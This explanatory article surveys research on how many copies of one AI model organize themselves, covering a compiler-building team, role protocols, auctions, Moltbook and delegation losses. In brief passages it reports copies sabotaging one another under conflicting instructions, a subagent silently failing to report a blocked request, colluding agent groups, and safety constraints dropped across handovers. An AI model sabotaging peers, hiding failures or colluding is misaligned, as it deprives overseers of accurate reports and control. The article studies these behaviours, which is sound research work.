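# Emergent organizational structure among many copies of one AI model

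## What copies of one model share, and what an organization of them is

A same-model team is a group of AI agents that run on one trained model and work together on one task. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, though on ordinary PCs it still needed an existing compiler for one start-up step.

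No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared code and removed its claim. A new session then started with no memory of earlier work beyond the code and notes in the folder. Carlini gave five agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. The others mostly took up whatever looked like the "next most obvious" problem.

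Other teams are far larger. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the agents had found a case in which the equations break down.

A *model* is one trained set of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the system responds to text. A computer can run any number of *instances*, or copies, from those weights. Each instance is a running agent with its own *context*, which is everything it has received, read or written so far. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies tools, messaging, memory and limits. In the compiler project, it consisted of the loop that restarted agents, the shared folder and the claim files. Many harnesses also have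 an *orchestrator*, an instance that divides a task among other instances, called *subagents*. Claude Research, one of the products discussed in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), has a lead agent as its orchestrator and subagents for searching and for citations.

### Same weights, different contexts

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. They write the behaviour of every member as a single function, π(a | θ, c), which gives the probability of an action a (a stretch of text or a call to a tool) for weights θ and context c. Member i acts according to π(a | θ, cᵢ), where only the context has an index because all members have the same weights. The members therefore share skills, habits of planning and phrasing, and the kinds of error they tend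 to overlook. A member is a specialist only because of what its context contains.

The context includes the role prompt, the agent's part of the task, the messages it has read and the results of its own work. The harness can also give copies different tools and budgets of time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Even two copies with identical contexts can write different first sentences, because the function π yields probabilities and the harness usually draws from them at random. Each sentence then becomes part of its writer's context, so the copies' later outputs can differ even more.

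Copies of one model may not diverge much. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Carlini saw something similar when the compiler team reached the Linux kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. This is weaker evidence that copies behave alike, since 16 human programmers blocked by one bug might have done the same. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts, but still to behave much more alike than people would. Copies with the same habits can make the same mistakes, so a copy checking another's work may miss its errors.

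The harness determines how separate the copies' contexts are. In Avalon-M1, any agent can open a teammate's full *trace*, the record of its reasoning, messages and tool use. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) built teams of a much smaller model in which an agent sees only the messages that its teammates choose to send and it chooses to read, not their reasoning or tool results. What a copy learns during a task stays in its context, or in messages and files, and doesn't change the weights. Only further training does that, and it changes every copy at once. Zarov and colleagues compare the weights to a gene pool, because when a specialist role succeeds in training, the habits behind it become available to all later copies.

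### The parts of a structure and where they come from

Organizational structure has four parts: who does what, who may direct whom, who talks to whom, and how the group reaches decisions. Designers of multi-agent software drew up similar lists before language models existed. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) takes its list from MOISE+, a specification language in which a designer defines the roles, the groups, the communication and authority links between them, and what each role must or may do.

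They then compared two teams that differed only in the manager's authority. Both teams had the same five roles, prompts, tools and data, and both wrote reports on 43 laptops. In one team the manager could send work back for revision up to twice, while in the other the manager could only comment. A panel of judge models rated the second team's reports higher, by 0.42 standard deviations on usefulness and 0.34 on clarity. This suggests that changing a single authority link can change the product, though the teams mixed several models and the result may not hold for copies of one.

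A designer can impose structure. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, built a system for writing documents in which one agent drafts, a second checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software prevents the third agent from opening the sources, so it needs no instruction to avoid them.

Imposed roles are the oldest form of organization in language-model teams. In 2023 the CAMEL framework paired two chat agents, one acting as a user who gave instructions and the other as an assistant who carried them out. ChatDev set up a virtual software company in which agents acting as executives, programmers, reviewers and testers completed the phases of a project by talking to one another. MetaGPT wrote a firm's operating procedures into the prompts, so that agents with titles such as product manager, architect and engineer handed one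 another documents. In all three, people decided the jobs and the order of work before the task began. By August 2025 Epoch AI expected such hard-coding to fade. It noted that even Claude Research relied on a prompt that specified how many subagents to start, but thought developers would instead train models to make that choice.

Agents can also improvise structure during a task. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source programs to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. The benefit is uncertain. On the parts of the code that independent agents had also searched, both groups found about the same number of flaws per token.

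Structure is *learned* when training produces it. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four copies with no leader, roles or turn order, and rewarded only the team's result. In a maze-like search, the trained agents with a way to communicate repeated nearly 50% less of one another's work. In Avalon-M1, training produced a layer of leads between the chief executive and the other specialists.

| Team | Who does what | Who directs | Who talks to whom | How it decides |
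|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's compiler team | Agents claim tasks; five have standing jobs | No agent | All, through shared files only | First claim wins; automated tests guard the code |
| Anthropic's flaw-finding team | Agents specialize on their own | No agent | All, on a forum | Peer review, then a separate arbiter |
| Avalon-M1 | The chief executive writes the roles | The chief executive hires, fires and sets tools | All, by channel and direct message | The chief executive can end the task |
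| s3 | Agents divide the work as they go | No agent | Any agent to any other | One correct answer from any member is enough |

Most real teams mix the three origins. Zarov and colleagues impose a chief executive and let training shape the structure below it. Jha and colleagues leave roles open, but their prompt suggests useful kinds of message. A researcher can separate learned from improvised structure by running the same harness with the weights from before and after training and comparing the structures that form, but an outsider studying a commercial model usually lacks the earlier weights. An agent that starts a task list unasked may have worked out the idea on the spot or may be repeating a trained habit, and its trace could look the same either way.

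Imposed structure also varies in how much it depends on the model's cooperation. A file lock works whatever the model does, but a job title in a prompt has an effect only if the model acts on it. When Anthropic asked teams to build a fantasy game, it told some to form particular kinds of team and others to take assignments from a chief executive. Neither instruction made much difference compared with a plain request to work together, but all the games were bad, so the test was unlikely to reveal a modest benefit.

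### Which human problems carry over

Human organizations have structure partly because people can attend to so little at once. Herbert Simon and James March based a 1958 theory of organizations on this *bounded rationality*. In Waites's summary, no one person has enough attention, memory and computing capacity to weigh everything relevant to a complex problem, so an organization splits the problem into manageable parts and sends the information about each part to whoever decides on it.

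Simon later illustrated the benefit with two watchmakers, each of whom builds watches of a thousand parts. The first assembles all the parts in one sequence and must start again after any interruption. The second builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted, the probability of completing a thousand steps without interruption is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, while a run of ten steps succeeds about nine times in ten. The second watchmaker is about four thousand times faster, after allowing for the extra units to assemble and the work each watchmaker loses at an interruption.

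Copies of a model still have this problem, because each can take in only so much text at once. Waites treats that limit as directly analogous to bounded rationality in people. Carlini had to stop the tests from printing thousands of useless bytes into the agents' contexts. The compiler sessions also resemble the second watchmaker's method, since each left a finished piece in the shared code before a fresh agent took over.

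Copies of one model also face the problem of scattered information, because sharing weights does not give one copy access to what another has just read. Jha and colleagues gave each of N agents a private number and asked the team for the full sorted list. If each number reaches a given collector intact with probability q, independently of the rest, that collector has the whole set with probability q^(N−1). At q = 0.9, this is 73% for four agents and 21% for sixteen. Agents must not only send facts but also take into account the ones they receive. Anthropic split the evidence for a decision among four copies, so that the facts they all held favoured the wrong option and the facts that only single members held favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent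 with all the facts was right almost every time.

Firms audit, supervise and reward employees partly because employees have aims of their own. Copies of one model may not have conflicting interests, because they have no separate salaries or careers and start with the same dispositions. But their context can still give them conflicting aims. When Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible instructions about the same program, they sabotaged one another. Training can also create such conflicts. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own success instead of the team's, cooperation suffered. Whether copies have a common interest seems to depend more on their instructions and rewards than on their shared weights.

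### Team theory and the superorganism

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out *team theory* in a 1972 book. It concerns groups whose members share one payoff and differ only in their information. Member i observes yᵢ and follows a rule αᵢ that turns the observation into an action. The payoff depends on everyone's actions and on the state of the world. A designer looks for the rules and the pattern of communication that maximize the expected payoff, net of the cost of communicating. The rules and communication still have to be designed even though no member needs an incentive to be honest or to work hard.

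Jha and colleagues' teams have nearly this form, extended over many steps. Every member receives the same reward, R = S(1 − 0.25u), where S is 1 if any member reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the fraction of the team's token allowance that it spent. A team that succeeds on half its allowance earns 0.875. Training runs eight separate teams on the same problem and reinforces everything written by members of the teams that scored above average, without estimating which members deserved the credit.

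In Marschak and Radner's theory, the designer can write a different rule for each team member, but copies of one model all follow the single rule π. Suppose two copies with identical contexts face two equally urgent bugs, and the team earns 1 for each bug fixed. If both copies always make the same choice, the team earns 1. If each picks at random, it earns 1.5 on average. If a claim file adds to the second copy's context that the first bug is taken, the team earns 2. The copies agree perfectly about the goal in all three cases, so agreement does not explain the rise from 1 to 2.

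*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) is an early argument that copied minds would nonetheless cooperate unusually well. It considers emulations, software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do the same work. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for one short job, delete it and start a fresh one. The owner could also test the saved version's loyalties exhaustively, and every copy would begin with those loyalties. Experience might later change a copy's values, but never by much if the copy was willing to be deleted after a limited time. The result would be a *superorganism*, a group of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims and able to cooperate without courts or contracts. Shulman argued that in a competitive market, even a modest productivity advantage could let such groups displace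 copies that cared about their own survival. Shulman's seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this argument in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that minds with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly, and that copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind that has learned everything they learned. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the same gains at less cost. He granted that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate.

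Present-day teams already have part of Shulman's arrangement. Carlini's agents worked in short sessions before fresh copies of the same weights replaced them, although the notes they left behind could pass on mistakes as well as lessons. The evidence so far favours Hanson on coordination. In Anthropic's game-building trials every team ran on a single model, yet 80 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more of their changes, mostly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged changes at a high rate while doing real work on shared files.

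## How identical agents come to do different work

Copies of one model can divide a job only if they make different choices, but copies in the same situation tend to make the same choices. Anthropic reported several cases of this in August 2026, including one in which 18 of 30 agents picked the branch name "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop, agents wrote short fiction with no guidance on the subject, and agents in several separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked a group of agents to work together while each built something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws a scene by calculating the paths of light rays, or a compiler that can compile its own source code. These agents could message one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

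A team covers fewer tasks when its agents favour the same one than when they pick at random. Suppose 30 agents each pick one of 30 tasks without seeing the others' picks. If each picks evenly at random, any given task goes unpicked with probability (29/30)³⁰, or about 0.36, so the team covers about 19 tasks. Now suppose each agent picks the same favourite with probability 0.6, the share that chose the common branch name, and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other 29 tasks. The team almost certainly covers the favourite. It covers each other task with probability 1 − (1 − 0.4/29)³⁰, or about 0.34, which adds roughly 10 more. The total is about 11 tasks, with 18 agents on average working on the favourite.

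Agents that make the same choice can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

### Why chance and job titles are not enough

One apparent remedy is randomness. Raising a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is, makes copies differ more often. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, worked out how far this can go. If N copies choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

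(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N−1)/K),

which they reach only by choosing evenly. For two agents and eight targets this is 7/8. For 30 agents and 30 tasks it is about one in 780 billion.

Randomness also does harm when a task needs several agents on the same target. Anything that makes two agents more likely to choose different targets makes them less likely to choose the same one. Two copies that choose evenly among eight targets pick the same one 12% of the time. If both favour the same target and each picks it 60% of the time, they match 38% of the time, but they also choose different targets less often. Many jobs require agents to match at some points and split up at others, and no level of randomness makes both likely. Yuan and colleagues call this the *symmetry trap*.

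One test gave two copies of the same model ten steps to collect eight balls. The copies chose at the same time and exchanged no messages. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it. At temperature zero, copies with identical prompts never finished, and neither did copies labelled Leader and Follower, because the labels distinguished the agents but didn't specify which balls each should collect. Both copies picked the most obvious ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

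Asking each copy to predict what its teammate would do helped only partly, because a copy mostly consults its own reasoning to make the prediction. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to separate. The agents could already meet without predicting. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 plays of simple games between copies, reports a similar result. Identical reasoning helped when both players gained by choosing alike and hurt when they had to choose differently. Knowing it was playing against itself gave a copy no way to break the tie, and could push both players toward the same rule of thumb.

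Simple deterministic rules have this difficulty too. *LoopBench* (2025) places agents in a ring with an odd number of members and asks each to pick one of two colours so that as few neighbours as possible match. It leaves deterministic greedy rules out of the comparison because they provably fail on symmetric rings. If all the agents start with the same colour and follow the same greedy rule, they all switch together in every round. To choose different colours, they need either different information or a rule that treats them differently.

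Yuan and colleagues' own remedy is a prompt that asks each agent to divide the work among the whole team, based on what every member can see, and then do the part assigned to its label. Copies might, for example, number the balls from left to right and give the odd ones to the Leader. Because the copies reason alike, they tend to arrive at the same division. Across the benchmark, this method succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 71.1% when agents with the same inputs predicted their teammates' actions. The method depends on a shared view of the scene, which copies lose once each has spent an hour in its own part of a large project.

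### Assigned tasks and locks

The most direct solution is for a designer or an orchestrator to give each agent a separate part. A role prompt works well when it specifies the work, as Carlini's did for the five agents with standing jobs in the compiler project. For example, two worked on the speed of the compiler and of the code it produced, and another criticized the design and improved its structure. But someone must know the parts in advance, and an orchestrator that splits the job badly passes the mistake to every agent below it.

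A lock, such as the claim files in Carlini's project, removes the need for the planner. If the 30 agents above used one, the first would claim the task they all prefer, the second would take the next choice, and so on until the team had covered all 30 tasks. The copies' habit of choosing the same names may even help, because a lock stops two agents from claiming the same task only if both describe it in the same way.

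Locks fail when nobody can break the work into named items. Compiling the Linux kernel was one such task, which is why all 16 agents ended up on the same bug. Carlini fixed this with a new test program that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it broke, the program could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC as well. Different agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the agents' compiler, and finding those required a further search for pairs.

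Carlini used the same idea in the routine tests. Each agent had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample stayed the same for each agent, so that it could recognize a new failure, but differed between agents, so that together they covered all the tests. In both cases the harness made the agents' contexts differ, and their work diverged as a result.

### Announced intentions and finished work

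Agents can also divide work by telling one another what they intend to do, or by reading what others have already done. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared these options across more than 20,000 task runs, with teams of 4 to 256 agents. The main comparison covered four protocols. The table's pilot scores come from 8 copies of GPT-4.1-mini on the two hardest of four task levels. The later scores come from 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system.

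| Protocol | How an agent gets its role | Model calls for N agents | Pilot score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Chooses after reading the finished work of every agent before it | N, one after another | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | The first agent assigns all roles, and the others work in parallel | N + 1 | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | All announce an intended role, read the announcements, then decide | 2N, in two rounds | 0.510 | – |
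| Shared | All decide at once, with a record of roles from earlier tasks | N, in parallel | 0.503 | – |

A separate judge model rated each result from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the score is the sum of these ratings divided by 16. In the later comparison, Sequential therefore received 14.0 points out of 16 and Coordinator received 12.3.

Dochkina attributes Shared's low scores to duplicated roles, which arose because no agent could see what the others were choosing at that moment, and Broadcast's low scores to intentions that changed between rounds. The symmetry problem may also help explain Broadcast's result. If eight copies all announce that they will be the security analyst, all eight read the same list and may all switch to the same alternative. Under Sequential, the fifth agent has four finished contributions in its context and the sixth has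 five, so no two agents face the same choice. Sequential is slower, because each agent must wait for all the earlier ones, and an early mistake can influence every agent that reads it.

Dochkina concludes that a fixed order with freely chosen roles beats both central control and full autonomy. But Sequential agents both choose their own roles and read finished work, while Coordinator agents are assigned roles and work in parallel without seeing one another's results. In another test, which comes closer to isolating the choice of role, eight copies of Claude scored 0.594 with roles they chose themselves and 0.574 with fixed ones. GLM-5, an open-weight model, did better with fixed roles (0.574) than with chosen ones (0.519).

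Dochkina infers from this reversal that there is a capability threshold below which a team needs imposed structure, but two models are weak evidence for one. GLM-5 also gained 12% from Sequential over Coordinator, nearly as much as Claude's 14%, so it could organize itself well enough when it had others' work to read. The paper is also inconsistent about abstention, where an agent declines to take part. It reports a rate of 0.8% for GLM-5 and 8.6% for Claude, but elsewhere says that models below the threshold abstain too much. Reading finished work probably accounts for more of Sequential's advantage than freedom over roles does.

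All the ratings come from AI judges, which may favour long answers, and all the tasks are synthetic. The judge was GPT-4o in the first two series of experiments and GPT-5.4 in the third. Each comparison within a series used a single judge, so the change of judge does not undermine the ranking of the protocols, but scores cannot be compared across series. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In one part of the third series, which used imposed structures, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689.

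Teams of eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, and teams of 64 produced 5,010. If each name stood for a specialization, teams eight times as large should have produced more than four additional names. In the larger teams, 54% of the names appeared only once. A model can easily invent job titles, and "compliance analyst" and "regulatory reviewer" count as two roles even if the work is the same. Evidence of specialization would have to come from the work, such as a drop in quality when two agents swap roles halfway through a task. The roles also disappeared after each task, whereas a human specialist carries skill from one job to the next. Dochkina regards this as an advantage because a model can change roles freely.

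In teams of 256 agents running GPT-4.1-mini, about 45% abstained on the easiest tasks, which had three to five steps. Abstention limited the waste, but it still left about 140 agents working on a five-step task. Teams of 256 scored 0.967 for quality, against 0.964 for teams of 64, and cost 4.6 times as much. Dochkina also reports that a hierarchy formed without instruction and deepened from 1.22 levels on the easiest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest. Depth here means the length of the longest chain of agents that depended on one another's output, so it does not show that any agent directed another.

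### Auctions

A market can decide which agent acts without a planner or a fixed order. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices coordinate people whose knowledge no central authority could collect, and in the 1990s Eric Baum built programs in which simple routines bid for the right to act. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a project from Harvard and MIT, applies the idea to copies of one language model whose weights stay fixed. Each agent consists of two prompts, one for deciding whether to act and one for acting, plus a bid and a balance of virtual money.

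At every step, each agent judges whether its skills apply to the current state of the task. Among those that say yes, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent pays the system, and the last one collects the reward if the task succeeds. Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor 4 and a verifier 5, and the reward is 10. The planner pays 3 and receives 4, the executor pays 4 and receives 5, and the verifier pays 5 and receives 10, so all three profit. If the planner had left the task in a state where no other agent would act, it would have lost its 3.

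Agents also pay rent at intervals, and the system removes those that run out of money. Some replacements get a slightly altered version of the richest agent's prompt, and others get a failed agent's prompt rewritten to correct the failure. The first time a new agent is eligible to act, the system sets its bid just above the highest rival's, which guarantees it one trial, and never changes the bid again. An agent whose bid exceeds what its work earns eventually goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model write the bids, but the fixed rule worked better.

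The auction prevents two copies from doing the same step at once, because only one acts at a time and the system breaks ties at random. The differences between the copies start in their prompts, not in the auction, and people wrote the first prompts. The designers supplied planners, executors and verifiers for mathematics, and gave each financial research agent one of four tools. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes societies of 10 to 17 agents with roles "largely defined through prompts". Selection then refined the designers' initial division of labour.

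Qi and colleagues' main result is that agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, raised their score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.9% to 57.0%, while a single agent on the same model scored 51.9%. The 57.0% comes from the best run, and the mean was 43.9%, below the single agent's score. The starting score was low partly because each agent's output was limited to between 64 and 256 tokens, a limit the single agent did not have.

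In financial research, the mean score was 52.5%, against 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools. The test had 20 questions, so the gap is one and a half questions. Removing the auction lowered the mean to 48.0%, a loss of less than one question. The mean fell to 33.5% without new variants of successful agents, and to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting and selecting prompts, and little from the bidding.

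Some specialization did survive competition. When the researchers added an agent with access to all four financial tools, its lineage briefly grew, then shrank back to one agent, while specialists in searching company filings and the web grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had accumulated broad instructions, and the specialists' prompts had become more precise. But selection can also merge roles, so that a worker takes over the checking once done by a separate agent. In the scientific-research trial, one executor's prompt grew over several generations from four instructions to eight. The new instructions included checks that separate verifiers had performed, such as substituting an answer back into the original equations. Descendants of this agent produced nine of the eleven successful training episodes, and verifiers had less to add.

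Collusion is another weak point. Payments within a group of agents cancel out, so bankruptcy is certain to remove a colluding group only if every part of it that might survive loses money to the outside. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a group that breaks even could persist or become a monopoly.

A later paper, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), ran a simulated news-research market entirely on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. The market closed 82% of the accuracy gap between a single small agent and a preview of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost. Some of the gain may come from running more agents and would therefore appear under other arrangements too.

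### Large teams that divide their own work

The 45 agents that Anthropic set to hunt for security flaws had a forum, but no auction or assigned roles. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. Agents in the same arrangement running on Opus 4.8 found 41.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from the totals. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search the core code of each program, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Both groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The team had both a forum and the freedom to search anywhere, so testing agents with that freedom but no forum would show how much the communication added. Mistakes also did little harm in this task, because an agent that misses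 a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work.

Anthropic's game-building trials removed that protection. Teams of 10 to 80 agents, each with its own virtual machine, spent 12 hours building one fantasy game in a shared code repository. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed changes, and the drop was steepest for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, both models completed few of their proposed changes, of which Sonnet 4.6 made 876. Many changes conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

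To find out how the newer models avoided this, Anthropic measured how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents, giving more weight to files that the agent had mostly written. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. The typical agent on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview had a low score because it kept to its own files. Giving each agent its own files is a real division of labour, which human programmers also use, but it doesn't determine who makes the parts fit together. All the models ran under the same conditions, so Sonnet 5's ability to share files and still merge its work probably comes from training, which can also change roles more directly.

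Naming one agent chief executive barely changed the results of these trials. Similarly, the titles Leader and Follower in Yuan and colleagues' work did not settle which agent should take what. The chief executive could have assigned the files, so the small effect may reflect how these models manage more than hierarchy itself.

### Moltbook

Claims that agents organize themselves at a much larger scale rest mostly on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has over two million registered agents. Within days, posts described a religion called Crustafarianism and a self-governing republic with a draft constitution. The agents ran on various models, including Claude, GPT and open-source ones, and the public data does not record which model each agent used. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence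 about copies of one model. Differences in models and in owners' instructions should have made it easier for agents to take up different roles.

Yee and Sharma (2026), in *Molt Dynamics*, analysed three weeks of activity by 90,704 agents. They grouped the agents by their position in the network of replies and found six clusters. One cluster, of agents that did little, contained 93.5% of the population. Active contributors made up 4.9%, and agents that connected different communities made up 1.5%. The active agents differed much more in how central they were than in what they did. The six clusters scored high on a standard measure of separation (0.91 out of 1), mainly because the inactive group was so large and uniform. When Yee and Sharma instead grouped agents by 42 features of their behaviour, including what they wrote and when, the score fell to 0.45.

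The agents rarely worked together. Of 60,045 technical discussions, 164 met the criteria for collaboration, which included at least three agents and five comments. Only 11 of the 164 (6.7%) reached the threshold for success, and the average quality of the 164 was well below that of similar discussions with one or two participants. The quality score is crude, since it rewards code, tests, long comments and technical vocabulary. Long discussions among many agents may also have been about harder problems. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a large population of agents will form working teams without a common task.

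Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined how much of the activity came from the agents themselves. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that the site then claimed. Most agents used software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that irregular posting indicated a person giving instructions. Li measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts, divided by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores 0.25. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as under human influence.

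Li then traced six themes that had drawn worldwide attention, including a religion called Crustafarianism, claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first post about Crustafarianism came from an account that posted at irregular intervals, and the theme fell to just over a third of its earlier frequency after a shutdown forced owners to log their agents in again.

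Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human control, since a faulty server or changes to the prompt could also produce it. Li treats the 44-hour shutdown as the main check on the method but gives two incompatible accounts of what followed. According to one, the human-run agents returned first because every agent needed a new login, while according to the other, the autonomous agents returned first because they needed none. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful. The evidence of coordinated posting is firmer. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments in the early data, almost all of them on one day, and when several of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

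## How one instance hands work to another

In an orchestrated team, unlike on Moltbook, one instance has the job of dividing up the work. It writes a brief for each part, starts subagents to carry out the briefs, reads their reports and merges them. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested this process with an orchestrator and subagents that ran on the same model. Each task asked for several independent facts, such as the release years of five books. In one version, a single agent with web search looked up everything itself. In another, the orchestrator could not search and had to send each question to a subagent that could.

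The test covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open-weight models. The single agent and the delegating team both averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff. On later facts, which the models could not have learned in training, the single agent averaged 75% and the delegating team 66%. Orchestrators that could choose whether to delegate averaged 64%. The effect varied widely between models. On recent economic growth figures, GPT-5 scored 89% alone and 35% with delegation, while the smallest model, Qwen3-30B, did better with delegation in six of eight comparisons.

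### One task from start to finish

The orchestrator first splits the list of books. This takes few tokens, but no search can start until it is done. Splitting the list also removes the clues that the books give about one another. The five books in each question all came out in the same year, so an agent that looked up all five might notice an answer that didn't fit with the others, while a subagent with only one title could not.

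The orchestrator then writes the briefs. The questions listed titles without saying whether they were books, songs or something else, and GPT-5 often guessed. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it told a subagent to find the release year of a song with the same name. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, but the question was about the novel. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and its brief named a medium for one of the newer books, the medium was right only 6% of the time, compared with 63% for its first search query when it worked alone. A single agent can also guess wrongly, but it has a better chance of correcting the mistake because it sees both its guess and the search results.

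Next, the subagent starts with a fresh context. This is the main attraction of delegation, because the computation needed for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Suppose the search results for each book fill L tokens. One agent that keeps all five sets makes about (5L)²/2, or 12.5L², comparisons between tokens. Five subagents make about 5 × L²/2, or 2.5L², plus the comparisons needed for the briefs and reports. If the subagents run at the same time, the team waits only for the slowest search.

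Teams of agents often use more tokens than a single agent, because they search more widely and each subagent has to read its own instructions. Epoch AI reports that Claude Research used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Running searches in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

The subagent then sends back its answer, and everything else it saw stays in its own context. That keeps the orchestrator's context short but can hide failures. In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to take growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked the request. The subagent did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same obstacle. On items where a site refused access to a page, single agents got 73% right, compared with 54% for teams that had to delegate. Telling subagents to report such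 failures helped only a little.

Finally, the orchestrator merges the reports and decides which to accept. One orchestrator rejected a book's correct publication date, 2016, because its own recollection was 2022. Orchestrators rarely rejected correct answers outright, but they sent the same question out again after 6% to 9% of correct answers, so the work was repeated. Merging also looks like the weakest step in *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models as orchestrators of subagents running on various models. A judge model generally gave the orchestrators lower marks for combining results than for splitting or assigning tasks.

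Stojanovska and colleagues' tasks are a hard test for delegation. Four or five short searches probably fit in one context, so the teams took on the overhead of handing over work but gained little from shorter contexts. The accuracy scores also don't measure whether a team finished sooner.

### What several handovers do to information

Work passes through more handovers when a team has layers of management or one coordinator replaces another. Suppose a constraint, such as "do not publish before the lawyer approves", has a 95% chance of surviving each handover. Its chance of surviving four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If a task has ten such constraints and each survives independently, the chance that all ten survive four handovers is about 13%. Copies of one model may not lose constraints independently, though. If they all tend to keep the same kinds of detail, a constraint that survives the first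 handover is more likely to survive the next.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how constraints weaken when one model call hands work to another. In the tests, one call reviewed an action and correctly noted that it lacked a required approval. A second call wrote a handover, and a third chose what to do without seeing the full policy. When the handover stated the constraint in full, the third call never took a forbidden action. Light summarizing removed or weakened the constraint in 25% of cases, although no forbidden action followed. If every handover removed or weakened constraints at that rate, only 32% would be intact after four handovers.

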